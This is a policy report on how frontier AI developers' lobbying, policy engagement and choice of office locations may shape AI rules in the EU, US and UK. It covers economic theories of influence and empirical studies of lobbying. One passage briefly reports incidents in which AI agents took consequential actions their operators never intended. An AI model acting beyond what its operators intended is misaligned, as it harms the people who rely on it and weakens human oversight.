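# Do AI companies' lobbying and office locations shape national AI rules?

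## What lobbying, policy engagement and influence mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All are American except Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Alphabet, Google's Californian parent. These companies deal constantly with the governments that are deciding how to regulate them. They also choose where to open research offices, and governments compete for those offices because they bring skilled jobs and investment. The question in this report is whether these dealings and office choices cause countries to adopt different rules.

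As of December 2026, AI rules differ widely between the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. The EU has a general AI law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's guide *AI Act*. Since 2 August, the Commission's enforcement arm, the AI Office, has been able to demand information from companies, order changes and levy fines, according to *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, by the legal-technology vendor HaystackID. The United States has no general federal AI law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the country's patchwork of AI rules to survive the November midterm elections, though they think a federal standard could follow. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according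 to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws (known as pre-emption) and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI law and wants an international agreement before it writes one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But ministers have proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require model testing, according to Elle Smith (2026), who objects to the proposal in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The bill had not yet passed at the end of November, according to the Prime Minister's Office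 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### How companies deal with governments

Lobbying is communication with officials or legislators intended to affect a public decision, whether or not the law requires its disclosure. Disclosure laws often cover only part of this. The United Kingdom's statutory register, for example, covers consultants who lobby ministers for paying clients but not a company's own staff. Policy engagement is a wider term for all of a company's dealings with government on policy, including lobbying, answering consultations, giving testimony and sharing technical information. Whether an exchange is lobbying depends on its purpose, and one conversation can have two purposes. An engineer who explains to a ministry how her company tests its models is sharing information, but if she adds that the deadline in the ministry's draft is too short, she is also lobbying.

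The most direct channel is a meeting or a call. On 28 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do about it.

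Much of the rest is done in writing. Companies send legislators draft amendments, which are replacement wording ready to insert into a bill. They also respond to consultations, in which a government invites comments on a published proposal before deciding. The British government plans to consult industry on the detailed AI rules that would follow its cyber security bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Some companies publish their own policy programmes. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, mentions a 13-page industrial policy from OpenAI that proposes new taxes and a wider social safety net, and a 22-point plan that the French developer Mistral presented in Brussels.

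Executives also testify before legislative committees, usually in public, and sit on boards that advise ministers. Companies sign agreements with ministries, such as to supply software or to let government scientists test a model before its release. Some money also goes into elections. TechCentral.ie reported that a campaign called Leading the Future had assembled $100 million to back AI-friendly candidates in the 2026 midterms, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were among President Trump's biggest donors. Donations fall outside the definition of lobbying because they are not communications, although a donor may find it easier to get a meeting.

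Companies use these channels to lobby for tighter regulation as well as looser regulation. According to the same report, Anthropic's message to Washington centred on safety and tighter rules, while OpenAI was pushing to stop American states from passing their own AI laws.

### Why governments need some of the contact

A government that refused to talk to these companies would know much less about what it was regulating. Developers know how they trained a model, what went wrong in internal tests and roughly what the next model will be able to do, and outsiders mostly learn this when a developer tells them. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about several cases from that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had taken consequential actions their operators never intended.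 OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of those incidents themselves.

The dependence is partial. Narayan's list also included an incident from the AI Security Institute, the British government's own testing body. The institute had separately found that the length of the hacking or cyber-defence tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Few governments have a body like that, and even a good evaluator sees only what the company lets it see. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

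Regulators of other new technologies have had the same difficulty. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites earlier legal scholarship arguing that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to experts in the regulated industry. Dickinson expects companies the size of Google to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, which is the worry behind theories of regulatory capture. Partly for that reason, he concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to existing general law on fraud, negligence and contract, which he thinks is well able to deal with new technology. His premise is hard to dispute, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because a regulator can take information from a company without taking its advice. How often regulators manage to do so is an empirical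 question.

### Influence as a difference between two rules

Influence is the difference between the rule that a government adopted and the rule that it would have adopted without the company's action. Write $r$ for the adopted rule and $r_0$ for the rule that would have existed otherwise:

$$\text{influence} = r - r_0$$

Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no obligations) to 10 (the toughest rule anyone has proposed). A government publishes a draft at 8, a company lobbies for 2, and the final rule is a 5.

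The company's influence depends on $r_0$, the rule the government would have chosen without the company's lobbying. If the government would have stayed at 8, the company's influence is $5 - 8 = -3$, or 3 points toward a softer rule. But the government might have moved to 5 anyway, perhaps because the finance ministry disliked the draft from the start, or because hospitals and small software firms had warned that they could not comply. Then $r_0$ is 5 and the company's influence is zero. The draft, the lobbying and the final text are the same in both cases, which differ only in $r_0$, and nobody observes $r_0$.

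The same arithmetic covers some less obvious cases.

| What happened | Draft | Company's wish | Final rule | Rule without the company | Company's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government would have kept its draft | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 points softer |
| The government was softening the rule anyway | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | None |
| The company blocked a tougher version | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 points softer |
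| The company wanted a stricter rule and partly got it | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 points stricter |
| The lobbying annoyed legislators and backfired | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 points stricter |

Comparing drafts with final laws will miss a company's influence when it blocks a tougher version, because the text stays the same. The comparison also shows no change when lobbying backfires, even though the company has made its own position worse.

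Influence is harder to define when several companies want the same thing, as they often do. Suppose a government will lower a rule from 8 to 5 if at least one large developer objects, and two of them object. Without either one of the objections, the rule would still fall to 5, so each company has an influence of zero. Without both, it would stay at 8, so together the companies have an influence of 3. Both answers are correct, so anyone who estimates influence has to specify whether they are subtracting one company's action or the whole industry's.

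Burnham's appearance before MPs on 30 November shows how little even a frank account settles. He called for international guardrails on AI and, in the transcript that Byrne published, said that the intervention had come out of his recent conversations with the leading labs, Anthropic among them, where some people had told him that intervention was needed. Politicians rarely acknowledge a company's part so openly, and here the push was towards more regulation. But Burnham gave the AI Security Institute and talks with other leaders as sources too. The institute had just warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and he had promised back in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency. He might well have made the same speech without a single call to a company. (Nor are the four principles that he announced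 a rule yet, so on the definition above there is no $r$ to measure.)

Opening or closing a research office is an action, just as sending a letter is, so its influence can also be measured by comparing the rule a country adopted with the rule it would have adopted had the lab stayed away. This comparison works less well when a government accommodates a company that has done nothing. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported that the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had told the BBC that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models. If a minister holds back for that reason and no company has asked for restraint, measured influence is zero because no company acted, even though the minister's wish for the companies' technology decided the matter. Political scientists call this structural power, and showing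 it requires a different kind of evidence.

### Whether the means were fair

Press coverage of lobbying tends to confuse whether the contact changed the rule with whether the company used fair means. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does not answer the other.

Undue influence is influence gained through secrecy, unequal access, personal benefit or misleading information rather than open argument. Whether a company influenced a rule is a separate question from whether it acted properly. Suppose a draft law requires developers to run a safety test that nobody yet knows how to perform. A company points this out in a published consultation reply, independent researchers agree, and the government drops the test. The company has had real influence, possibly a lot, by fair means. Suppose instead that a company quietly promises an official a well-paid job in return for softening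 a clause, but the minister had already decided to soften it. The company has acted corruptly without influencing the rule. Someone who confuses the two questions will suspect the consultation reply because the rule changed, and assume the job offer worked because it was improper.

Of the four marks of undue influence, unequal access is probably the hardest to judge in AI. Burnham's office announced his calls to Amodei and Hassabis, and the topics, two days later. Few academics or campaigners can expect a call from the prime minister, but the two executives knew things about their own research that other people did not, which was a reason to consult them. Whether such access is unfair depends a good deal on what follows, such as whether officials check the companies' claims and hear critics before deciding. Personal ties raise a stronger doubt about fairness. Charles Thibout, a political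 scientist quoted by TechCentral.ie, says that many executives cultivate friendships with elected officials to gain "privileged channels" into public administrations, and points to the closeness between Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Such ties are evidence of access, but they do not show that any rule changed.

The same tests apply to companies that ask for stricter rules. Executives can exaggerate dangers as easily as costs, and a strict rule may benefit a rich company if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

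### Changes in content and changes in timing

A content change alters what a rule requires, whom it covers or how officials enforce it, while a timing change alters only when the rule is adopted or takes effect. The EU's AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, made one change of each kind, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

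The Omnibus changed the content of the AI Act by adding a ninth banned practice to its list of eight. According to the European Commission, from December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps.

The Omnibus made a timing change when it moved the start of the Act's high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For example, the Act treats software for sorting job applications as high-risk, so a company that sells it now has longer to comply. The postponement by itself did not remove any of the company's obligations.

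A sixteen-month delay still benefits a software company, which can keep selling its product without meeting the delayed obligations and has time to lobby for changes to them before they apply. But a delay ends unless lawmakers extend it, whereas a deleted obligation returns only if enough lawmakers vote to restore it. There is no agreed way to weigh a delay against a change in content. The Omnibus added one ban to the AI Act and delayed obligations by sixteen months, so a single strictness score for the result would mostly reflect how many points the scorer assigned to each month. Influence on content and influence on timing therefore need separate estimates, even when the same law changes both.

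## Theories of how lobbying and location could shape rules

Researchers cannot observe what a government would have done without a company's lobbying, but they can identify ways the company might have changed the rule and look for the evidence each would leave. For example, a lobbyist who is buying a decision would likely approach different people and offer them different things than one who is explaining a technology or helping a friendly legislator draft an amendment.

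### Lobbying as exchange

In exchange theories, companies give politicians money or favours and get policy in return. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, describe their model of trade policy as something "for sale". Each organised industry tells the policymaker how much it will contribute for each possible policy. The policymaker wants contributions, which help at the next election, but also cares about general welfare, and chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the two:

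$$G = C + aW$$

Here $C$ is total contributions, $W$ is society's overall welfare and $a$ is the weight the policymaker puts on welfare. Suppose that softening a safety rule would save a developer \$30 million but leave society \$50 million worse off overall. If $a$ is 0.5, the policymaker will agree in return for any contribution above \$25 million, so the developer can pay enough and still gain. If $a$ is 1, the contribution would have to exceed \$50 million, which is more than the developer would save.

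In a later version of their model that includes elections, Grossman and Helpman find that interest groups typically give to both parties and rarely give more than the minimum needed to influence policy. Parties put more weight on public welfare when a larger share of voters know the issues, so contributions should have the least influence when the public is paying attention.

The theory has some gaps. No court will enforce such a bargain, so either side can take what it was promised and fail to deliver its part. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, also note that the payments look small. In one careful study of American farm bills, farm groups raised their contributions by only about \$180 during the 1985 debate. Donors mostly gave to legislators who already agreed with them, and groups with no money to give also got meetings.

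The point about small sums applies less now, because it concerned political action committees, whose gifts to candidates are capped by law. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, "super PACs" can raise unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) reports that they raised \$1.5 billion in the 2018 election cycle. The \$100 million that Leading the Future assembled for AI-friendly candidates is far larger than a \$180 gift. Money on that scale can also change who wins elections, and so change policy without any bargain between donor and candidate.

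### Lobbying as information

Political scientists more often treat lobbying as a way of giving policymakers information. Economists have more often tested exchange models, in which interest groups donate to politicians in return for favorable policy, but Bombardini and Trebbi attribute this to the available data, because donations are recorded and expertise is very hard to measure.

The difficulty with information is that the expert has a stake in the decision. Grossman and Helpman (2001), in *Special Interest Politics*, model a policymaker who wants the rule $p$ to match the facts $\theta$, which only the lobby knows. The lobby wants a rule that differs from $\theta$ by a bias $\delta$. Each side loses more the further the rule is from its own ideal:

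$$\text{policymaker: } -(p-\theta)^2 \qquad \text{lobby: } -(p-\theta-\delta)^2$$

Take the strictness scale from 0 to 10 again, and suppose that the right rule is either a 3, if a new model is fairly safe, or a 7, if it is dangerous. The developer knows which, and always wants a rule somewhat lighter than the right one. If its bias is 1 point and the model is dangerous, it would like a 6. Telling the truth gets it a 7, which is 1 point away, and lying gets it a 3, which is 3 points away, so it tells the truth. If its bias is 3 points, it would like a 4 and does better by lying. The government can work this out too, and stops listening. In general the lobby is believable only if its bias is at most half the gap between the two possibilities:

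$$|\delta| \le \frac{\theta_H - \theta_L}{2}$$

With a whole range of possible facts, all equally likely, the lobby can credibly report only which part of the range the truth lies in. The number of parts $n$ has to satisfy

$$2n(n-1)\,|\delta| < \theta_{max} - \theta_{min}$$

On the 0 to 10 scale, a developer with a bias of 1 point can credibly say only whether the right rule is above or below 7. With a bias of 2.5 points or more, it can't credibly say anything about the right rule.

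The model implies that a developer that wants light rules is believable when it reports that its own AI system is dangerous, because the report runs against its interest. The same warning should carry less weight from a developer that is campaigning for strict rules. Adding more lobbies can help only if their biases are opposed, and even then the government will not be fully informed. If two lobbies lean the same way and report in public, officials learn no more than they would from the more moderate one alone, so they may learn little more from consulting ten developers who all dislike a rule than from meeting one.

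All of this assumes that the government cannot check what it hears. A testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute can check some of it, which makes lying riskier and honest reports more useful.

If a company changes a rule by giving the government information, the company has influence, but the new rule may be closer to what the government already wanted. Hall and Deardorff doubt that this happens often in legislatures, because lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, who need no persuading, and legislators have plenty of other sources. The objection about other sources is weaker for frontier AI, where developers know facts that few other people do.

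### Lobbying as help for allies

In Hall and Deardorff's own theory, lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them do more about an issue, without changing anyone's mind. Legislators care about many issues and have too few staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can help by supplying analysis, draft text and information about what other legislators are planning.

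How much a lobbyist's help increases an office's work on AI depends on the form of the help. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours, spends 20 of them on AI and 80 on everything else, and would divide any extra time the same way. If a lobbyist gives it a finished speech on AI that saves 10 hours, the office has the equivalent of 110 hours. AI gets 22 of them, a gain of only 2, and the other 8 extra hours go to other issues. If the lobbyist instead matches each hour the office spends on AI, the same 20 hours produce 40 hours' worth of work. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this matching grant, because a lobbyist's idea for an amendment is useless until someone in the office works on it.

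The theory explains why lobbyists go to their strongest allies and mostly leave opponents and the undecided alone. It also explains why legislators welcome research groups that have no money for campaigns, so the same mechanism works for charities asking for stricter AI rules. In the model, "progress" includes delaying a policy the legislator dislikes. *What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) extends the idea from lawmaking to oversight, where lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge the decisions of government agencies.

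When companies lobby legislators who already agree with them, the effects show up in amendments, speeches and questions, so a researcher who looks only for changed votes will miss them. But lobbyists pick the most committed legislators, who would have been active anyway, so a link between meetings and amendments doesn't by itself show that the meetings mattered.

### Capture

The three theories above concern single decisions, while capture is a lasting state in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's own efforts. *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their benefit. An industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would enter to share it, so it does better with rules that keep new firms out, hold back substitute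 products or fix prices.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses little and has no reason to study the issue, while the industry gains a lot and can offer a party votes and resources. Stigler saw limits on what industries can get, such as political bargaining giving small firms more weight than they have in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest got 3.8%.

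One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 if it served only one. It looks as though the railways shaped the rules for their rivals. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation for the pattern across states in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Long railway journeys are typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a government that cared only about safety might have set similar limits. A rule that suits an industry is therefore weak evidence that the industry captured the regulator.

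Stigler's theory also does not explain well why regulation begins. According to a retrospective in ProMarket (2021), industries have opposed new rules too often for the theory to account for their origin, and its main contribution is to explain what happens afterwards. California's 2018 consumer privacy law fits this view, because companies shaped the content of a law that public pressure had produced. According to Dickinson, a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed to pass their own law to head it off. Industry lobbyists supplied language that softened the bill instead of trying to kill it, and large firms could absorb its costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson uses the episode to illustrate capture, but he grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, so it is a better example of influence than of capture.

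Later writers have looked for capture that involves no payment. Kwak (2013), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators can come to see the world as the industry does. The mechanisms he names, as ProMarket lists them, are group identity, status and social relationships, meaning that officials lean towards the views of people who seem like them, whom they look up to or whom they know. This could plausibly happen in AI, where government testers and company researchers may have trained in the same university departments, but it would be hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them and that there is almost no data on officials' social lives. An official may oppose a rule, for example, because of a belief in free markets. A fair test would compare officials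 with similar politics but different ties to the industry.

The law professor Wendy Wagner has described a route that depends less on personal contact, which she calls information capture. Companies send an agency so much technical material that groups with small staffs cannot keep up, and the agency ends up debating the details only with the companies. This is almost the reverse of the information model above, because companies gain by making the facts harder to digest. If it happens, consultation records should show long technical submissions from companies and few replies from anyone else.

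### Why a government might listen to a company that can leave

Structural power can make a company's location matter even if it never lobbies. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained the mechanism in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Governments depend on private companies for jobs and growth but cannot order them to invest, so officials avoid policies that might put investors off, even before any company complains.

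Pepper Culpepper, who has done much to revive the idea, treats this power as something that varies and that researchers can compare. He and Raphael Reinke studied the 2008 bank rescues. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could decline the British government's terms. Healthy American banks depended on the American market and could not easily defy their regulators, so Washington got a better deal for taxpayers. Where the banks earned their revenue mattered more than where they had their head offices. This suggests that if an AI developer needs a country's customers, a research office there gives it less power over the government than the number of jobs implies.

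Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps to explain why governments listen to some companies more than others. It argues that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and that complaints carry more weight when leaving is a real option. By this reasoning, a company's objections are more persuasive if it can move. An AI developer can threaten to move researchers, withhold a product or cancel a data centre, but these threats differ in strength. The threat to cancel a data centre is stronger before construction, when the company can still build in another country, than afterwards, when it has already spent most of the money on the site. If a company's influence depends on its ability to leave, it should win more concessions before it invests than after the data centre is built.

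Under regulatory competition, if several countries want the same office, each has a reason to offer lighter rules than the others. Stigler noticed a related pattern in the licensing of American occupations. States had licensed barbers and dentists, who serve local customers. They had only partly licensed engineers and accountants, who worked in national markets, and had not licensed natural scientists at all. Regulating one part of a market is hard when employers can recruit in another part.

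Moving an office helps a company avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the office is. Planning law for data centres depends on location, and so, broadly, does copyright law on copying text to train a model. However, the main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. If a government weakened such a rule to attract a research office, companies that stayed away would benefit equally. Competition for labs should therefore soften rules on research and construction first. If it also softens rules on products, that is probably because officials want to show that they are friendly to the industry in general.

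### What pulls towards stricter rules

A government that regulates a large market can impose its rules on companies wherever they are based. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It requires a big market, officials able to enforce the rules, a willingness to set strict ones, and a target that cannot move away, such as consumers. A company that moves its staff out of the EU must still follow EU rules to sell to the 450 million people there. It must also be cheaper for the company to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions. Under these conditions, companies follow EU rules worldwide, and may then ask their home governments to adopt similar ones so that domestic rivals bear the same costs.

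AI only partly meets the final condition. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so rules about how developers train and test a model may well spread beyond Europe. Rules about particular uses may not, because developers can easily switch off a feature for European users. In either case, where the developer has its research office should make little difference.

A local office can also give the host government more power over a company. Regulators can question staff, inspect premises and seize assets, which is much harder when the company has no local presence. For this reason, the EU requires many AI providers based elsewhere to appoint a representative inside the Union. A country that hosts a large lab therefore has more to lose from a strict rule but also more means of enforcing one. It is unclear from theory which matters more, and the answer may differ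 between writing a rule, when the government is still worried about investment, and enforcing it, when the staff and equipment are already there.

Stigler's account depends on voters' inattention, and Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that companies do best on issues the public ignores. When the public is paying attention, politicians have more to lose by siding with business. Public demand can also explain a strict rule that a company supported, in which case the company may have had no influence.

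### Do incumbents want regulation?

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek apply this to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost \$5 million a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with \$10 billion in sales and 10% at one with \$50 million. Vipra and Korinek note that the heads of Google and OpenAI had both called for more regulation by 2023, and warn that such regulation could strengthen those companies' market positions whatever their intentions.

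Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that companies can capture regulators, but says that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about lobbying by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all have incomes to protect from AI. He says a central AI regulator would give them a single place to lobby for restrictions, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI's work.

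Ball's evidence for the first claim is thin. He cites only an article by Lina Khan about how Amazon planned its growth around existing antitrust law, which is weak evidence of how often the whole industry has asked for new rules. His second claim is much closer to Stigler's theory than it may look, because the railways that wanted limits on trucks were also an older industry trying to hold back a new one. On this view, AI companies are more likely to be in the position of the truckers, as the new industry that older ones want to restrict.

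Vipra and Korinek's evidence has gaps. A chief executive who asks for regulation might want to block rivals, but might also fear the technology, or expect a law anyway and prefer to help write it. They also report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate businesses that build on AI models rather than the companies that make the models. That would reduce the regulatory burden on these companies, but also on any new developer competing with them, so it fits poorly with a plan to keep rivals out.

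They also expect intense competition behind the frontier, including from models that anyone can download, so a few million dollars in compliance costs could matter there. The same amount would hardly matter at the frontier, where training a model already costs so much that few companies can try. This suggests that an incumbent that wants a barrier should ask for rules that cover smaller and open developers, and oppose exemptions for them. An incumbent that supports a strict rule covering only the largest companies is mostly raising its own costs.

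Neither side has shown how often incumbents seek rules to keep out competitors. The Californian privacy case fits a weaker version of the theory, in which incumbents seldom ask for a new law. Once one is coming, though, they push for a version that they can afford and smaller rivals may not be able to. This is more plausible, but harder to distinguish from an ordinary effort to keep costs down.

### Predictions to check

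More than one of these mechanisms can influence the same decision. If a government postpones a rule after companies complain, it may have learned that the technical standards were not ready, feared losing a data centre, or both. The table lists observations that would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Theory | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
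| Exchange | Officials move towards a company after it gives money or favours; companies pay both parties | Officials who received nothing move just as far |
| Information | Officials change position after learning new facts, especially facts that hurt the company's own case | Officials move without learning anything new |
| Subsidy | Existing allies do more work on the issue, often with the company's text; few votes change | Lobbyists concentrate on the undecided; allies do no more than before |
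| Stigler's capture | For years, rules protect existing firms at the public's expense | The industry fights the rules and loses |
| Cultural capture | Officials with close ties to companies side with them more than like-minded colleagues do | Officials' politics explain their decisions equally well |
| Information capture | Companies dominate technical consultations and critics drop out | Critics answer the technical points and change the result |
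| Structural power | Governments soften or delay rules unprompted, most of all where they most need the investment | Equally dependent governments regulate strictly |
| Exit and voice | Companies that could plausibly leave win concessions, mainly before they invest | Companies that cannot leave do just as well |
| Regulatory competition | Countries bidding for the same labs loosen rules on research and construction in turn | Countries bid with subsidies and leave their rules alone |
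| Brussels effect | Companies follow a large market's rules worldwide, wherever their offices are | Companies make separate versions or withhold products |
| Local enforcement | Governments enforce rules more effectively against companies with local staff and assets | Companies without an office comply just as well |
| Voter demand | Rules tighten as public attention rises, even over company objections | Rules stay put when attention rises |
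| Regulation as a barrier | Large developers back costly rules for smaller rivals and oppose exemptions | Large developers support exemptions or oppose the rules outright |

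## What causal studies of lobbying in other industries found

Economists and political scientists have studied lobbying by banks, energy firms, universities and many other interests, mostly in the United States, where a 1995 law makes organisations report what they spend on it. Checking whether the biggest spenders in these reports get what they want can be a badly misleading way to judge lobbying's influence, and much of the better research is designed to avoid this problem.

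### Why spending is a poor guide to influence

The review *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) reports broad agreement that interest groups lobby more when more is at stake. In American states, for example, groups spend 19% more on lobbying during budget periods. A company will therefore tend to spend most on the bills that threaten it most, and those bills may be likely to pass however much it lobbies.

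Suppose a company ignores weak bills, which have a 10% chance of passing, and fights serious ones, which would have a 60% chance if it did nothing. Its lobbying works, and cuts the 60% to 40%. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that the bills the company fought passed four times as often as the bills it ignored, and may conclude that lobbying backfires. The comparison has mixed up two things:

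$$\underbrace{40-10}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{(40-60)}_{\text{effect of lobbying}} + \underbrace{(60-10)}_{\text{difference between the bills}}$$

This is confounding, because the seriousness of the bill affects both the spending and the result. Confounding can also make useless lobbying look effective, as when a company only backs bills that are going to pass anyway.

Opponents' spending makes the effect of lobbying even harder to measure. If a developer raises a bill's chances of passing by ten percentage points and a consumer group lowers them by ten, the result is the same as if neither had lobbied. Lobbying that blocks a rule doesn't show up in the text of the law either, and Bombardini and Trebbi point out that companies often lobby to prevent changes, such as the loss of a tax exemption.

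Research on mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of lobbying. A study by Igan, Mishra and Tressel, which Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen describe in *The Power of K Street*, found that American lenders that lobbied heavily also made riskier loans and did worse in the crisis. Perhaps they were lobbying for weak rules or expected a bailout. They might also have specialised in riskier parts of the market, although Igan and her colleagues had some evidence against that. Lenders with risky loans also had more to lose from tighter rules, and so more reason to lobby.

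### Who wins in Congress

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) studied ordinary cases of lobbying in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, because famous scandals are a biased sample. They sampled organisations from disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to the fees that social workers receive in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the participants into 214 sides, each with a shared goal, and followed every issue for about four years.

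Mostly, nothing happened. Policy had not changed on almost seven issues in ten after two years, or on about six in ten after four. The richer side won about half the time, whichever kind of resource the researchers counted:

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders or senior agency officials as allies | 55 | 56% |
| Recent government officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
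| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Finances of the businesses involved | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Party leaders or the White House as allies | 31 | 45% |

None of these figures differs significantly from chance, but Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless. Rich organisations often shared a side with poor ones, and when one side mobilised, the other usually did too, so only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. On seven of those, the richer side defended the existing policy and won six times. On the other twelve, the richer side wanted change and got it five times, which is still a better rate than usual for people seeking change.

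A statistical model that accounted for government officials' positions gave similar results. For sides defending existing policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources relative to opponents raised the chance of keeping that policy for two years from 76% to 94%. For sides seeking change, it raised the chance of getting at least some of it from 17% to 32%. So an advantage that opponents don't match helps, and a company that stopped spending while its opponents kept spending could well lose ground. The 50% figures don't measure this effect because they come from contests in which both sides had already responded to each other.

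After four years, the advantage was weaker for defenders and no longer statistically significant for challengers. Money may have affected when policies changed more than whether they eventually did. But the study wasn't designed to test this, and elections and other events over those four years could also have obscured the effect.

The president mattered far more than money. Sides defending the existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Companies may still have influenced policy by helping to persuade the administration.

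The study measured whether each side got all, part or none of what it wanted. This is a form of preference attainment, meaning how close the outcome is to what a group asked for, and it captures whether a policy passed and, roughly, what it contained. The random sample of issues makes the findings representative, but it does not remove the confounding, because lobbyists still chose where to spend. The study also misses earlier lobbying, which the researchers point out had partly shaped the policy in place at the start, so business may already have won the arguments that mattered most to it.

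Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, addressed the confounding by modelling how each side decides what to spend. She tracked individual policies instead of bills, because provisions move from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar energy failed with one energy bill in 2008 and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Using software that compares wording, Kang traced 538 energy policies through 445 bills in the Congress of 2007–08. Forty-five of the policies (8.4%) became law, but only five of the bills did, so counting bills would have missed most of the successes.

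In the model, coalitions of coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy companies decide how much to spend on each policy. The chance that it passes is

$$P = \frac{\pi + F}{1 + F + A}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance without any lobbying, and $F$ and $A$ measure the pressure for and against, which grow with spending but at a diminishing rate. With no lobbying, $F$ and $A$ are zero and the chance is simply $\pi$. Enough spending by supporters would push it towards 1, and enough by opponents would push it towards 0.

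Actual spending was far from either limit. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by about 0.05 percentage points, and the largest effect in the data was 0.4 points. When both sides lobbied on a policy, about a fifth of the effect cancelled out. Kang still estimates an average return of 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much. An average policy was worth \$802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about \$292,000 on each policy it lobbied. At that value, changing a policy's chance of passing by even 0.1 percentage points would be worth about \$800,000. This helps explain why companies keep lobbying even though it rarely changes whether a policy passes.

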